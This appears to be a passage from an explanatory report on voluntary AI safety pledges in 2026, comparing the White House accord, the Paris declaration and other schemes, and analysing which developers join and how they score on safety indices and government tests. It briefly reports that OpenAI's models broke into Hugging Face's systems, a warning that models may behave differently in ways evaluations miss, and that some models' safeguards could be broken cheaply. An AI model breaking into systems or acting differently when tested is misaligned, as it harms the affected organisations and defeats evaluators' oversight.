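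Critics fear that the accord will take the place of a law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories and the White House seemed to disagree about what came next. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

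The accord probably did not block an imminent federal law, because Congress was already at an impasse. It could make a later law less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Whether that would be a bad trade depends on how likely the law was without the accord.

People who agree on how weak the accord is can still disagree about whether it was worth signing, because they differ on how likely Congress is to pass a law. Suppose a law would prevent 40 serious incidents over the next few years and a pledge alone would prevent three. If the pledge cuts the chance of a law from 20% to 10%, the expected number of incidents prevented falls from 8 to 6.7 (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 3). If the pledge instead cuts the chance from 5% to 2%, the expected number rises from 2 to about 3.7.

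Oversight required by law can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory government testing before release. The testers could not have blocked a launch, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could have released its model anyway. The testing centre's staff and equipment would limit how effective such a requirement could be.

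Pledges have also sometimes led to laws, as companies' voluntary safety policies did in California. But Trump has so far resisted new safety rules, so the critics' fear is more reasonable this time, at least for federal law. The accord does not affect the state laws that already bind these companies.

### The Paris declaration

Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine companies and the leaders of nine countries signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

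| | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Outside checks | An auditor assesses each company's controls | Developers support independent evaluation of models, where appropriate |
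| Publication | No requirement | Non-sensitive evaluation findings, in a standard format |
| Shutting down models | No requirement | Developers build in ways to stop models, including during training |
| Role of law | Possible later | National authorities set or recognise standards and oversee compliance |

The Paris declaration goes further, especially on publication. If the signatories publish comparable test results in a shared public repository, outsiders will learn things they could not learn from the signatures alone. How much they learn will depend largely on who decides which findings are sensitive, which the declaration does not specify.

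In the declaration, developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These conditions weaken the promise. For example, a company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing them is its existing practice. The declaration also sets no deadlines and appoints nobody to check whether companies comply.

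Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies operating in the EU must already obey the AI Act. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so there may be few US standards for the promise to cover.

The promise to build in ways to shut down models covers only operations within a developer's control. It excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, which Mistral publishes and Hugging Face hosts. The declaration acknowledges that users can remove a model's safeguards but commits no one to a remedy.

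Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the American government did not sign the Paris declaration, but it does not record who was invited. A company that mainly wanted Washington's goodwill would have had little to gain from signing it. Hugging Face signed it alongside OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few months earlier.

### What another signature adds

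All six companies in the White House accord had already joined the Seoul commitments, as had five of the nine in Paris. Each new signature from the same company is weaker evidence than its first.

In the earlier model with 200 developers, joining a programme without pressure raised the chance that a developer was safe from 50% to 67%. Suppose the developer then joins a second programme that attracts the same shares of safe and unsafe developers. If the two decisions are independent for each type of developer, the chance rises to 80%. But if every company that joined the first programme automatically joins the second, the chance stays at 67%, however many more pledges follow in the same way.

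The September accord added some duties. Its first layer largely repeats earlier promises to test models for dangers such as hacking and help with weapons, though the clause about models' own break-ins is new. The outside audit is newer, and for most of the six companies the accord turned it from a possibility into a commitment. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that leading developers' safety policies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, though Anthropic had already committed to third-party audits. In an earlier review, METR described three companies' policies as expressing only an intention to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

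The accord also omits the Seoul commitments' requirements that companies set limits on risk and stop if they could not stay within them. The Seoul commitments still stand, but a company that breaks them can now point to a newer pledge that it has kept. Signatories could make this harder by listing the duties in each new pledge that they were not already carrying out, much as Wang and colleagues proposed for the 2023 commitments.

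When the six companies name their auditors, the contract terms will be more informative than the names, especially whether the auditor may publish its findings and whether managers can dismiss the auditor.

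## Which developers join, and whether joiners are safer

Of twelve leading developers, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined all five of the main schemes: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code, an American testing agreement and the September 2026 accord. The other nine are each missing from at least one scheme, though not always because they refused to join.

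In the table, "in part" describes xAI, which signed one chapter of the EU code, and Meta, which reportedly accepted the administration's review framework but has not announced a contract with the American testing centre. "Unknown" means that a developer has not publicly joined and that public records don't show whether it refused or was never asked.

| Developer | 2023 commitments | Seoul | EU code | US testing | 2026 accord |
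|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Anthropic | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Google | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Meta | Joined | Joined | Refused | In part | Joined |
| xAI | Unknown | Joined | In part | Joined | Joined |
| Microsoft | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Unknown |
| Amazon | Joined | Joined | Joined | Unknown | Unknown |
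| Mistral | Unknown | Joined | Joined | Probably not invited | Probably not invited |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not invited | Probably not invited |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not invited | Probably not invited |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not invited | Probably not invited |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Joined | Unknown | Probably not invited | Probably not invited |

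The table has 27 gaps, and only one of them, Meta's rejection of the EU code, is a public refusal. The label "probably not invited" is an inference. NIST, the standards institute that houses the testing centre, says President Trump told the centre to work with leading American developers, and the accord came out of a White House lunch. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because both probably had a chance to sign. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support among the guests.

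The European Commission invited every developer to sign its code, so the Chinese companies' absence from the list of signatories is better evidence of reluctance than their absence from the American schemes.

### Nationality and open weights

Nationality explains most of the cases in which a developer did not join. Counting partial participation, the seven American developers joined in 30 of 35 cases and the five foreign developers in 3 of 25. Much of this difference arises because three of the five schemes were American, but it remains large in the other two, Seoul and the EU code, which American developers joined in 13 of 14 cases and foreign developers in 3 of 10.

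Nationality does not fully explain which developers join. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed at Seoul, while Meta rejected a European code that most of its American competitors signed. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no signatures on that statement from the leaders of the other eight developers it covers.

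Open release of model weights matches the pattern in the table nearly as well, because all five foreign developers let anyone download at least some of their models. Developers that do this may stay out because they cannot control downloaded copies, which makes some promises harder to keep. Meta, which has published the weights of some of its strongest models, is the only American developer in the table to have refused a scheme outright.

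But Mistral publishes weights and signed the whole EU code, and Meta signed the White House accord. The table has at most one American developer that publishes its best models and no foreign developer that doesn't, and separating the effect of open weights from that of nationality would take several of each.

### Cost, contracts and goodwill

The burden of compliance explains some choices that nationality cannot. Meta rejected the EU code, which has detailed measures and is backed by a regulator, but signed an accord whose terms Basu summarised as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." xAI accepted the code's safety chapter and avoided its copyright chapter. Mistral and Zhipu signed at Seoul, but by June 2026 neither had published the safety policy it promised, so signing had placed little burden on them.

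The G7's Hiroshima process requires more work. Developers fill in a long questionnaire covering seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes their answers in full. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had submitted substantial reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had submitted none.

Microsoft and Amazon do not fit this explanation. They signed the whole EU code, which is probably the most burdensome of the five schemes for a large company, but not the accord, which is one of the least burdensome.

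Dependence on the American government's contracts or goodwill would explain why xAI, whose owner SpaceX is a major federal contractor, joined the testing programme and the accord but accepted only part of the European code. It also fits OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says the government asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. The explanation also fits Mistral, which sells mainly from Europe and joined the European code but no American scheme.

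Anthropic is the clearest exception. It gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop two limits on military use, yet it has joined everything in the table. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services to the American government and had as much reason as most to please the president, but neither is listed in his accord. A company with many government contracts may find it easier to stay out, because the government depends on it too.

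### What the AI Safety Index measures

If better safety practice explained participation, the developers that joined most would score best on an independent assessment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, publishes the best-known such assessment, most recently in July 2026.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Most of it came from public documents. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

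The "current harms" area is the most useful to compare with participation, because it covers how models and safeguards perform rather than what companies promise.

| Developer | Schemes joined | Overall grade | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | 5 | C (2.28) | C |
| Google | 5 | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 3, and 1 in part | D+ (1.32) | D− |
| Zhipu | 1 | D− (0.88) | C− |
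| Alibaba | 0 | D− (0.87) | C− |
| xAI | 3, and 1 in part | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F (0.47) | D− |
| Mistral | 2 | F (0.33) | F |

The three developers that joined all five schemes have the three highest grades. Among the other six, participation predicts grades poorly. Alibaba joined none of the schemes but scored higher than xAI and Mistral. It also did better than Meta on current harms.

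The index counts joining towards a company's score, so it is a partly circular test of whether joiners are safer. Five of the ten indicators in the information-sharing area concern voluntary cooperation: the G7 reports, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and the superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. If the experts had weighted all ten equally, going from zero to full marks on those five would have raised a company's overall score by about a third of a point (4.0 × 5/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33). That could reorder the bottom of the table, but it is only about half the gap between Google and Meta.

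Leaving out the whole area and averaging the other five letter grades changes the ranking only by swapping Zhipu and Alibaba, which were nearly tied.

Even then, some circularity remains, because the index also grades companies' safety policies, which the Seoul signatories had promised to publish, and gives credit for outside testing before release. A company that answers the survey can also supply favourable evidence that nobody else has. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure, a problem that also affected the scores for the White House commitments.

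A developer can also earn a top grade while weakening its promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

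Testing the models directly avoids the circularity. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's could each be broken for under $300. All four developers had signed American testing agreements, so having one did not distinguish the strong safeguards from the weak ones.

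Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in 2024, while Google and xAI signed less than three months before the results came out. Longer experience with government testers may have improved Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards (a treatment effect), or the two companies may equally have signed early because they already took safeguards more seriously (a selection effect). Only results from before August 2024 could separate the two effects, and the models on sale then were very different.

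### Why a dozen companies are too few

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all joined, and they took the top three places among the nine companies in the index. If joining had nothing to do with safety, the chance of this would be 1 in 84, so it looks like strong evidence that joiners are safer.

Other comparisons of the same nine companies give weaker results. Seven signed at Seoul, and the two that did not, Alibaba and DeepSeek, ranked sixth and eighth. The ranks of two companies picked at random would add up to at least as much one time in six. The four that signed the whole EU code ranked first, second, third and last, and four random companies would do at least as well by the same measure one time in seven. Comparing only the five American companies removes differences in nationality, but the three that joined everything would take the top three places by chance one time in ten.

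A researcher could get an impressive result by using membership in all five schemes as the test, or a null result by using Seoul. A fair test would fix the comparison before anyone saw the grades. With nine companies, the difference would also have to be very large to rule out chance.

These calculations also treat each company's decision as separate, but often it was not. Zuckerberg and Huang gathered support for the September accord among a group of executives, so its six signatures are closer to one decision than to six. Huang told reporters afterwards that developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball.

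Even a reliable link between joining and safety could be a selection effect. The three developers that joined everything are American and well funded, have large safety teams, and were among the first that governments approached.

### Chinese developers' own pledges

DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in none of the five schemes, but both have signed safety commitments in China. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government, published the commitments in December 2024, and 17 companies signed them, including Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises closely resemble the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023.

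The index has no indicator for the Chinese commitments, although it gives credit for signing at Seoul and in Brussels. A Chinese developer can therefore look less cooperative than it is. The institute tries to reduce this bias by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. Companies in China must remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. These duties mainly concern content rather than catastrophic accidents.

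There is little public evidence on whether the signatories kept their promises. No outsider appears to have scored them promise by promise, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The index is an indirect check, and its findings are mixed. None of the three companies had published a full safety policy. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese competitors about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Zhipu had some arrangements for responding to incidents. The reviewers attributed the two companies' grades mostly to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety, and described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

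A Chinese company's signature is probably also weaker evidence of its intentions than a Western company's, because Chinese developers depend heavily on their regulators' approval and the alliance is close to the government.

### Testing without consent

Governments can examine some Chinese models without anyone's agreement. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of the company's published scores.

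The testers found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did.

These results probably understate how easily criminals could misuse the model. CAISI tested it with its built-in safeguards in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them. The results may also differ from what customers of Z.ai's own service would see, because Z.ai can add filters there.

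The centre had already examined other Chinese models. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and in April 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It kept publishing such reports after the White House reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its findings. The halt in publication therefore seems to apply mainly to the American companies that agreed to testing. The public can now read more from the centre about developers that never signed an agreement than about those that did, although some of the American companies' scores appear in the reports on Chinese models for comparison.

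A test that developers cannot avoid by staying out is useful for measuring safety. But an American agency chose which models to examine and which results to publish, and it had an interest in showing that foreign competitors were behind. That bias is less of a worry in one test, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the British institute took part. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model, which Moonshot launched on 16 July and planned to release for download by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

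The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not say whether the company had helped. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Results from a separate set of 41 tasks make the gap more convincing. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in those tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

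Such tests may also miss some behaviour. In a report with another committee's chairman, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is possible, but it is equally true of American models, and the warning is hard to check. There is better evidence that open models generally have weaker safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a comparison of models working as autonomous agents in which open-weight models did worst.

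The main drawback of testing without consent is that the results can come too late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, when nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

Companies can leave more time for checks by offering a model through their own service before they publish its weights, as Moonshot did. Z.ai went further with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks of extra security checks and to limit the most sensitive hacking functions at first to selected partners and verified users. This plan was close to what the White House asked of OpenAI in June, though Z.ai had no known agreement with the American government.
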